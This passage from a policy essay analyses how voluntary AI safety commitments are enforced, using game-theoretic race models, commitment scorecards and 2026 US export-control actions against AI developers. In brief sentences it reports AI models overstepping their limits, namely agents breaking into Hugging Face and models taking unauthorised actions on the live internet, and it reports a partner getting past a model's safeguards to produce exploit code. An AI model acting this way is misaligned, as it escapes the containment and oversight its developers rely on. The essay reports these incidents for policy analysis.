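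The program itself may have done more to reduce accidents than pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and found fewer accidents at those whose owners had joined. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, so R is large and G is small, whereas few outsiders notice slightly higher routine emissions.

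An accident at one company also harms its competitors. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that accidents at one chemical company did more harm to others in the industry after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. A company that ignores this harm will take too little care, so its competitors have a reason to police it. But King and Lenox point out that antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

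Researchers have judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, much more successful than Responsible Care. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own critical assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly concludes from other industries that effective programs rely on pressure from government or campaigners and on impartial checks. This is consistent with Short and Toffel's finding that companies kept their promises when regulators watched them closely.

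Frontier developers' early commitments resemble Responsible Care. The companies choose their own thresholds, report on their own progress and face no expulsion. But there are only a few of them, so each can watch the others more easily, and each has a larger stake in its industry's reputation than a small chemical company does.

### A race between two teams

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI development as a race between two teams to complete 100 rounds and win a prize of 10,000. Playing safe slightly reduces a team's payoff each round and keeps its speed at 1, while playing unsafe avoids that reduction and lets the team move at speed s, which is 1.5 in most of the results. An unsafe winner risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

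Suppose the chance of a disaster is 60%. Two safe teams share a prize worth 100 per round, so each gets 50. An unsafe team that beats a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 per round. The team has a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so it gets 60 on average. Two unsafe teams get an average of 30 each. These figures leave out the small costs and revenues in each round.

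| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays safe | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Team plays unsafe | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

Each team does better by playing unsafe, whatever the other does, so both play unsafe and get 30 each instead of 50. Whether this happens in the race depends on the chance of a disaster. Safety is better for the two teams together when that chance is above 1 − 1/s, but teams that copy whichever strategy earns more will settle on safety only when it is above 1 − 1/(3s).

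| Chance of a disaster, with s = 1.5 | Better for both teams together | What teams do without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle range needs a rule. A regulator that punished all unsafe play would also slow down teams in the lowest range, where Han and colleagues consider the risk worth taking. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance, and regulators usually don't know the risk of a new technology.

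The alternative is to let teams choose whether to commit. Before the race, each team can offer to play safe, and the commitment binds only if both agree. A team that commits and then plays unsafe loses speed as a punishment, but a team that never commits can play unsafe without penalty. The most important strategy in the model is to commit, play safe if the other team also commits, punish it if it breaks the commitment, and play unsafe if it refuses to commit. A team that refuses therefore gains no lead over a rival that uses this strategy.

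Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players, who tend to copy more successful ones, to see which strategies spread. At low risk, most players refused to commit and played unsafe. In the lower part of the middle range, most used the conditional strategy. At higher risk, most played safe without needing a commitment. Commitments therefore improved safety in the middle range without slowing development at low risk.

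This works only if punishment is effective. In one version, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punishing team's from 1 to 0.7, so the punishing team still wins. In another, punishing a cheat stops the punisher completely, and some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results without slowing the honest team.

The institution in the model punishes every broken commitment, so the model leaves out enforcement discretion. The payoffs above allow a rough correction. Suppose the institution punishes only some cheats, and a punished cheat loses the race and gets nothing. When the chance of a disaster is 60%, unpunished cheating on a safe partner earns 60 and honesty earns 50, so the institution must punish more than one cheat in six to deter cheating. When the chance is 40%, unpunished cheating earns 90, and the threshold rises to about 44%. An enforcer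 therefore has much more discretion when the danger is obvious to the companies than when they think they will probably get away with the risk.

The penalty in the model is lost time. A $1 million fine would hardly slow a large developer, but an EU order to keep an AI system off the market could make the developer lose the race.

A more serious objection is that the model includes only the disaster's cost to the team that caused it. With s = 1.5, a 33% chance of disaster is worth taking in the model because the winner finishes sooner. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the prize, only risks below about 3% would be worth taking. The case against punishing companies that refuse to commit is therefore much weaker than it appears in the model when their AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon.

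### Weak rules and lenient regulators

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a company that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. They find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

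A simplified version of their model shows why. The two companies share revenue equally, and each unit of safety in the final product earns each of them 2. Adding n units costs a company n². Without regulation, each company adds one unit, the product has two, and the builder makes a profit of 3. Suppose a law requires the second company's product to have at least 1.8 units. The builder can then spend nothing on safety, because the second company must reach 1.8 by itself. The builder's profit rises to 3.6 and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. The second company's profit falls from 3 to 0.36, which is just enough to keep it in business.

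If the law also required the builder to add at least one unit, safety would return to 2. Laufer and colleagues found that well-chosen standards for both companies could leave both better off, because each could rely on the other to do its share. The state frontier laws apply to the builders of large models, so they avoid this mistake. However, the model assumes strict penalties and full compliance, so it can show how a badly targeted rule fails even when everyone obeys it, but not what happens when an enforcer settles or ignores violations.

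In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play a user who decides whether to trust an AI system, a developer who decides whether to follow the rules, and a regulator who decides whether to enforce them. When users trust the system, the developer earns 3.5 by complying. If it doesn't comply, it earns 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one.

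The regulator also has an incentive to be lenient. If the developer complies, enforcement wastes money. If the developer doesn't comply, enforcement is worthwhile only when the government's reward for catching it covers the costs, which requires a reward above 1 when regulation is cheap and above 5.5 when it is expensive. These incentives are much the same as in the inspection game.

The language models responded differently to these incentives. In single games, OpenAI's GPT-4o trusted and complied more when users could see the regulator's reputation, while Mistral Large trusted less. Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, whereas cooperation among Mistral's players fell and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the choice of language model profoundly affects the results. If two models given the same payoffs behave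 this differently, the experiment is better evidence about those models than about real regulators. The experiment would matter more if governments began using such models to help enforce rules.

### How well companies kept their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. A company got a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

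The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

| Commitment or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
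| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% on average; 8 companies scored zero |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Giving safety teams real authority and resources | 2 of 16 companies |
| Helping citizens understand AI's nature and limits | No company |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% on average |

The paper's text also gives 22.9% for protecting model weights, but the scores it lists for individual companies are consistent with 17%. The high score for labelling is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9%.

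These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that had excellent security but kept it secret for good reason would score zero. Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether a company did something because of its promise or would have done it anyway. OpenAI had the highest score at the end of 2024, but 19 months later, in 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a good record of publishing safety documents evidently didn't guarantee that the company could contain its own models.

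Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role, and let the public verify whether companies keep them. CSIS reports mostly low grades for the newer Seoul commitments, which suggests that they have had similar problems.

An auditor with inside access can find things that a scoring system based on public documents cannot. Anthropic gave METR internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

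### Clauses about rivals, and Anthropic's new policy

Some safety frameworks allow a company to change its commitments in response to a rival's behaviour. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

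Such a clause resembles the successful strategy in the race model, which is to play safe only if the rival team does. It signals to a rival that it can't gain a lasting lead by cutting corners. But teams in the model can see what their rivals do and punish cheats, while a real developer often has to guess how well a rival has protected its models.

A mistaken belief that one competitor has dropped its safeguards could lead every developer to weaken its own. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped its safeguards, and that either would then lower its own. The chance that both keep their full safeguards for three years is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%, even though neither wanted to weaken them first. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts before lowering its own safeguards should reduce this risk.

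Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had first published in 2023. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause training, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic may still delay development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

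One reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against a determined state. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors moving so fast.

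The first reason is serious, and the race model partly supports it. A safe team that races an unsafe one gets nothing and prevents no disaster. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change showed that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

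### Developers that slowed down anyway

Both companies nevertheless slowed down later in 2026. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It resumed frontier training without live internet access.

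Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. In the earlier illustration, a three-week lead was worth about $58 million to a developer with $20 billion in revenue. On the same assumptions, a six-week delay would cost that developer about $115 million if it pushed the release back by the full six weeks. Anthropic accepted a delay at least that long even though its rivals had not promised to wait.

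But the pauses are weaker evidence that the companies would have kept a firm promise to stop. Each company chose when to pause and for how long, and OpenAI's pauses followed failures that were already drawing regulators' attention. By the time Anthropic announced its delay, the European Commission had been questioning both companies for three months. Outsiders can't tell how much of the restraint came from concern about safety and how much from fear of an investigation. The pauses may also have little effect on the race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

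Anthropic also applied one of its own thresholds in an unusually risky place, an amended S-1, which is the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. The threshold, part of Anthropic's safety policy, is for AI-accelerated progress, and either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet it. On November 10, Anthropic stated in the filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said that it had not observed enough of a speed-up from current models.

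Investors can sue over a materially false statement in such a filing, and the company can be liable even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. A false statement there therefore carries more legal risk than one in a blog post. More people also have a reason to check it, since only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 but any harmed investor could bring a securities claim. The protection is incomplete because investors care about their own losses, and because it is harder to prove that an expectation was false than that a past event never happened.

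### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

Anthropic did not break its old policy by replacing it with a new one. Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments both allow revision. California law does too, but a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

This gives a developer a third option besides keeping or breaking a commitment. It can rewrite the commitment first and then do what the old version would have forbidden. It avoids the sanction and suffers only the damage to its reputation from retreating publicly. Suppose a developer would gain 50 from skipping some tests. It would lose 60 if it skipped them in breach of its framework, but only 15, through bad publicity, if it rewrote the framework first, so it rewrites the framework. Doubling the penalty for a breach would not change that decision, because the developer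 wasn't going to commit a breach.

The public is still better off when a company openly rewrites a promise than when it secretly breaks one, because customers, employees and legislators learn that the company's standards have changed and can respond. Critics could attack Anthropic's revision as soon as the company published it, but in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute a watchdog had to work out for itself whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

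Higher sanctions make breaking a precise promise less attractive, but they may also make companies less likely to offer one. Suppose a developer gains customer trust worth 10 by promising to finish a named set of tests before every release, and even a careful developer has a 5% chance of missing one of the tests by accident. With a sanction of 100, the expected penalty is 5, so the promise is worth making. With a sanction of 300, the expected penalty is 15, and the developer would do better to promise only "appropriate" testing.

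The evidence that SB 53 has led developers to weaken their commitments is thin. Anthropic weakened its policy less than two months after the law took effect, but the reasons it gave were competitors, testing and government inaction, not fear of the attorney general. OpenAI added its clause about rivals nine months before the law took effect. However, OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was that its own framework was ambiguous, which showed other companies how useful loose wording can be.

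A better test would compare frameworks before and after the law. As a baseline, METR counted the companies that gave conditions for halting a release or development a month before SB 53 took effect. Enforcement would be a likely cause if those numbers fell mainly among companies that the state laws cover, but competition would be the better explanation if they fell equally among companies outside the laws' reach.

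## When political leaders decide which rules are enforced

The threat of enforcement gives a developer a reason to keep its commitments only if keeping them lowers its chance of facing a case. Political leaders can remove that reason without reducing the number of cases if they choose targets on grounds unrelated to safety.

Suppose 70 companies have made safety commitments and 20 of them are breaking theirs. An enforcer that follows the evidence acts against half of those 20 (p_b = 0.5) and, by mistake, against a tenth of the other 50 (p_c = 0.1), which makes 15 cases. If the sanction is 100, breaking a commitment adds 40 to a company's expected penalty.

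Suppose political leaders want the enforcer to spare companies they like and pursue companies they don't. It acts against five of the 20 companies that broke their commitments and ten of the 50 that complied. It still brings 15 cases, but p_b is now 0.25 and p_c is 0.20, so breaking a commitment adds only 5 to a company's expected loss from enforcement. In the original compliance example, a company gained 50 from a breach and lost 20 outside the case, so it would now be better off breaking the commitment.

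### Errors that companies can predict

Economists have mostly studied enforcement errors as honest mistakes. Ivan Png, in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986), anticipated Friedman and Wickelgren's worry that higher penalties drive some careful people out of a useful activity. He proposed combining the penalties with a subsidy for that activity. In the example, the sanction would have to rise from 100 to 800 to restore the incentive of 40, and a company that kept every promise would then expect to pay 160. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (1994), treated accuracy as something an enforcer can pay for. Spending money to tell guilty companies from innocent ones can deter as much as spending it to catch more guilty ones.

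Companies can predict political favouritism and try to influence it, unlike honest error. Suppose the government favours half the companies in the example.

| | Favoured company | Disfavoured company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of action if it breaks its commitment | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Chance of action if it keeps its commitment | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Expected penalty that a breach adds | 3 | 7 |

The averages are still 0.25 and 0.20. Neither company gains much from compliance, because the favoured one faces a low risk of penalty and the disfavoured one a high risk whether or not they comply. But a disfavoured company that keeps its commitments could cut its expected penalty from 38 to 2 by winning the government's favour, so lobbying or agreeing to some unrelated request would be worth up to 36 to it.

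Elected leaders are entitled to set enforcement priorities, and a president who tells agencies to concentrate on AI models that can hack power grids may well raise p_b for the most dangerous breaches. Political direction does damage when enforcement depends more on a company's relations with the government than on its conduct.

### Companies that a government hesitates to punish

Officials may also punish a company less severely because they fear that a harsher penalty would harm others. In a well-known case from December 2012, HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, admitted failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American business. The Justice Department filed criminal charges but deferred prosecution for five years. HSBC paid the department and other authorities about $1.9 billion, roughly 9% of its pre-tax profit for 2011.

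*Too Big to Jail*, a 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, used internal Treasury records to reconstruct the decision not to prosecute HSBC. The Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecution, but its leaders overruled them. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had warned American officials that charges could destabilise the financial system. HSBC could also have lost its licence to operate in the United States if convicted. The report came from the administration's political opponents, but Attorney General Eric Holder had himself told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. He later said that no bank was too big to jail.

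A government's need for a company's products can have a similar effect. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to make the most advanced AI models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that relies on a model every day will be reluctant to let the government take it away.

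That protection is weaker when the government can buy from a rival. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the think tank Center for American Progress, links the department's dispute with Anthropic to negotiations over a contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The government's dependence on AI companies as a group may therefore protect those that cooperate and give it a reason to make an example of one that doesn't.

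### The voluntary framework

A phone call nearly stopped the federal government's main AI policy of 2026, an executive order. On May 21, the White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, after David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that a voluntary review of new models could become a licensing system (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

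Trump signed a version of the order on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The section on these reviews authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order gives nobody a right to sue over how agencies carry it out.

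A developer that read only the order would have concluded that it could decline a review without consequences, but ten days later that was much harder to believe.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

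Administration officials spent hours on the morning of June 12 trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. At 1 p.m., they gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a second model, citing a national security threat they did not describe, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The formal order arrived at about 5:30 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

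The legal tool was probably an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Officials and their allies gave several different reasons for the order.

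| Who gave the reason | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, in the letter | June 12 | None, beyond citing laws on technology that foreign military intelligence could use |
| David Sacks, on X | June 13 | A trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix it or withdraw the model |
| Unnamed sources | June | A group linked to China might have gained access to Mythos |
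| Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau | July | The government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model |

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks's account, and Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports the concern about China. None of these reasons is that Anthropic had broken its published safety framework.

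The trusted partner was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

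Other developers would draw different lessons from the two accounts. If Sacks is right, the government acted against a company that refused to fix a known weakness, and the order is evidence of a high p_b. If Anthropic is right, it had unusually strong safeguards and the government punished it for something its competitors' models could also do, so the order is evidence of a high p_c. The letter didn't establish which account is right, and the Commerce Department never published it.

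The order does show that a federal sanction can be large. Anthropic's main model was offline for 18 days. Under the assumptions of the earlier three-week illustration, losing 18 days of a new model's sales would cost a developer about $49 million, nearly 50 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. Commerce could impose that loss without going to court.

### What Anthropic agreed to

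The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the remaining licence requirements, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it also said it would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.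 It had already trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

Some of these promises probably make the models safer. But the commitments' specific terms remain secret, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell exactly what would break them. An EU commitment decision would at least have been made formally, under a published procedure.

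Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The threat to act if Anthropic breaks its commitments is unusually credible, because Commerce can reimpose a licence requirement with another letter, whereas the Justice Department had to prepare for a trial when Boeing broke its settlement. But the provision for changed circumstances weakens that threat, because Anthropic could keep every promise and still have the controls reimposed. Suppose the chance that Commerce reimposes them is 60% if Anthropic breaks its promises and 10% if it keeps them, so that keeping them lowers the risk by 50 percentage points. If a change in the political mood could raise the 10% to 50%, keeping them would lower the risk by only 10 points.

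### OpenAI's limited release

In late June, two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked on its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI complied, launching the model on June 26 to about 20 partners, with the government approving each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company objected publicly in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, writing that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration approved a wider launch on July 8, and OpenAI went ahead with it the next day.

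Conner argues that OpenAI must have had Anthropic's experience in mind. This inference is reasonable because Anthropic's models were still largely offline when OpenAI agreed. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June order.

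This threat could improve safety somewhat, since a developer that cooperates lets outsiders test its model. But a developer faces it for refusing to cooperate with officials, which is different from breaching a safety commitment. The order's reviews also concern models that a developer plans to release, so they might not catch careless internal testing, such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion weeks later.

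### A framework that nobody outside can read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents and then sued for them.

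On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Its index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged internal discussions. Protect Democracy had also asked which law authorised the framework and which companies were "trusted partners".

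Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer to the last question could affect whether breaches are detected. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions on the live internet in August. If the framework restricted foreign testers' access to models, p_b would fall for the breaches they are best placed to find.

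### Speed and predictability

The administration has a serious argument for acting quickly and privately. If attackers are learning how to turn a public model into a hacking tool, every day of delay helps them, and a detailed public explanation could teach others the method. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release. Kessler told the House committee that this kind of letter, unlike a licence application, doesn't need review by other departments. When asked about writing more rules instead, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

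Many critics accept part of the case for government control but object to how the government used its power. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that policy was being made by private letter. Keith Self, a Republican member, also questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement before examining the agency's policies.

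Critics on the right have made similar arguments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the voluntary programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, which may start with security and extend to what a model is allowed to say. Frazier and Rozenshtein support voluntary reviews but acknowledge that choosing trusted partners gives officials "a lever to pick winners and losers".

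Some evidence suggests that developers have responded by investing in relations with officials. Anthropic spent much of June meeting officials in Washington, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and promised dedicated teams to work on the government's priorities. This doesn't prove favouritism, since any company would talk to the agency that had shut down its main product. But Sacks's phone call in May had already shown how much access to the president could matter.

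Keeping the reasons for enforcement decisions secret also weakens deterrence when the administration is in fact acting only on safety grounds. Suppose a developer can't tell whether it faces the careful enforcer from the start of this discussion, which adds 40 to the expected penalty for a breach, or the political one, which adds 5. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects enforcement to add 22.5. If the developer would gain 50 from a breach and have other losses of 20, enforcement has to add at least 30 to deter it, so the developer has to be about 71% sure that the enforcer is the careful one.

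Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that the government keep its tests classified but publish a capability or computing threshold, so that developers know whether they face a review. Publishing the threshold would inform developers without revealing much to attackers.

### Federal pressure on state laws

The administration has also tried to limit enforcement by the states. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic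 discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override the states' frontier AI laws but hasn't, and a court would need a separate legal reason to strike one down. As of early December 2026, all three laws still stand, and California sued OpenAI in November despite federal pressure.

The pressure can still weaken deterrence, because the law may be removed before a case ends. In the original compliance example, suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress or a court removes the law before the state can collect a penalty. The chance of a sanction falls from 0.5 to 0.35 for a developer that breaks its commitment and from 0.1 to 0.07 for one that keeps it. A breach then adds 28 to the expected penalty instead of 40. Other losses of 20 bring the total expected loss to 48, so a breach worth 50 is now profitable.

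A state can reduce this risk by relying on consumer-protection law, which applies to every industry and would be much harder for Congress to preempt in an AI bill. But deception claims are strongest when a company has misled the public. If a developer quietly skips a test that its framework requires, it violates SB 53 more clearly than it violates consumer-protection law, so uncertainty about SB 53's future matters most for the breaches that are already hardest to detect.

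## Rules that keep enforcement credible while allowing negotiation

Developers will doubt a threat of enforcement under any law if the enforcer can always choose the easiest way out of a case. Legislators, judges and enforcers can limit that choice in advance without banning settlement. Some of these limits raise S, the sanction left after bargaining. Others widen the gap between p_b, the chance of action against a developer that breaks its commitment, and p_c, the chance of action against one that keeps it.

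### Penalties that rise with a company's record

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why companies often obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. His model has two groups of companies. Inspectors seldom visit the first group and often visit the second, where fines are also higher. A company in the first group that is caught breaking the rules moves to the second and can return once an inspection finds it in compliance.

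Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory with these numbers, among others:

| | Light group | Heavy group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Effect of an inspection on group | A violator moves to the heavy group | A compliant company has a 90% chance of moving back |

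Complying costs 200 a period in either group. A violation in the heavy group costs 150 on average, so a company that looked only one period ahead would break the rule. But complying also gives it a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of moving back to the light group, where a violation costs only 10 on average. If the company values each period at 90% of the one before, the move is worth about 277 to it. Complying therefore costs 50 more than violating now but brings an expected benefit of about 112.

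Over the long run, a company that starts in the heavy group loses 877 if it complies until it gets out and 1,500 if it never complies. Economists call this effect leverage, because the regulator gets compliance that the fine alone would not produce. Leverage depends on forgiveness. If a clean inspection gave only a 10% chance of leaving the heavy group, the company would lose 1,737 by complying, so it would keep breaking the rule.

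In this model, escalation does much more to prevent a second breach than a first. A company in the light group complies only if compliance costs less than the ordinary expected fine, which is 10 here. Otherwise it breaks the rule until an inspector catches it.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of companies. The model predicts no compliance in the light group and full compliance in the heavy group. The students complied 11% of the time in the light group and 63% in the heavy group, so the incentive raised compliance, but by less than predicted.

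US air-pollution enforcement provides evidence from real companies. The EPA classes some plants, including repeat offenders, as high priority violators, which it inspects more often and fines more. A 2018 working paper by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer describes a Texas oil refinery that entered this status after a leak in 2011. The next year, the refinery received double the usual fine for a minor release like ones it had had before. It left that status in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

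*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) measures what escalation achieves, using more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. It first estimates how costly fines, inspections, high-priority status and new equipment were to plants, based on when plants chose to invest. It then simulates a system in which every violator faces the same fines whatever its status. In the published version, removing escalation raises pollution damage by 164% if total fines stay the same. Keeping damage at its old level without escalation would require a 519% increase in fines.

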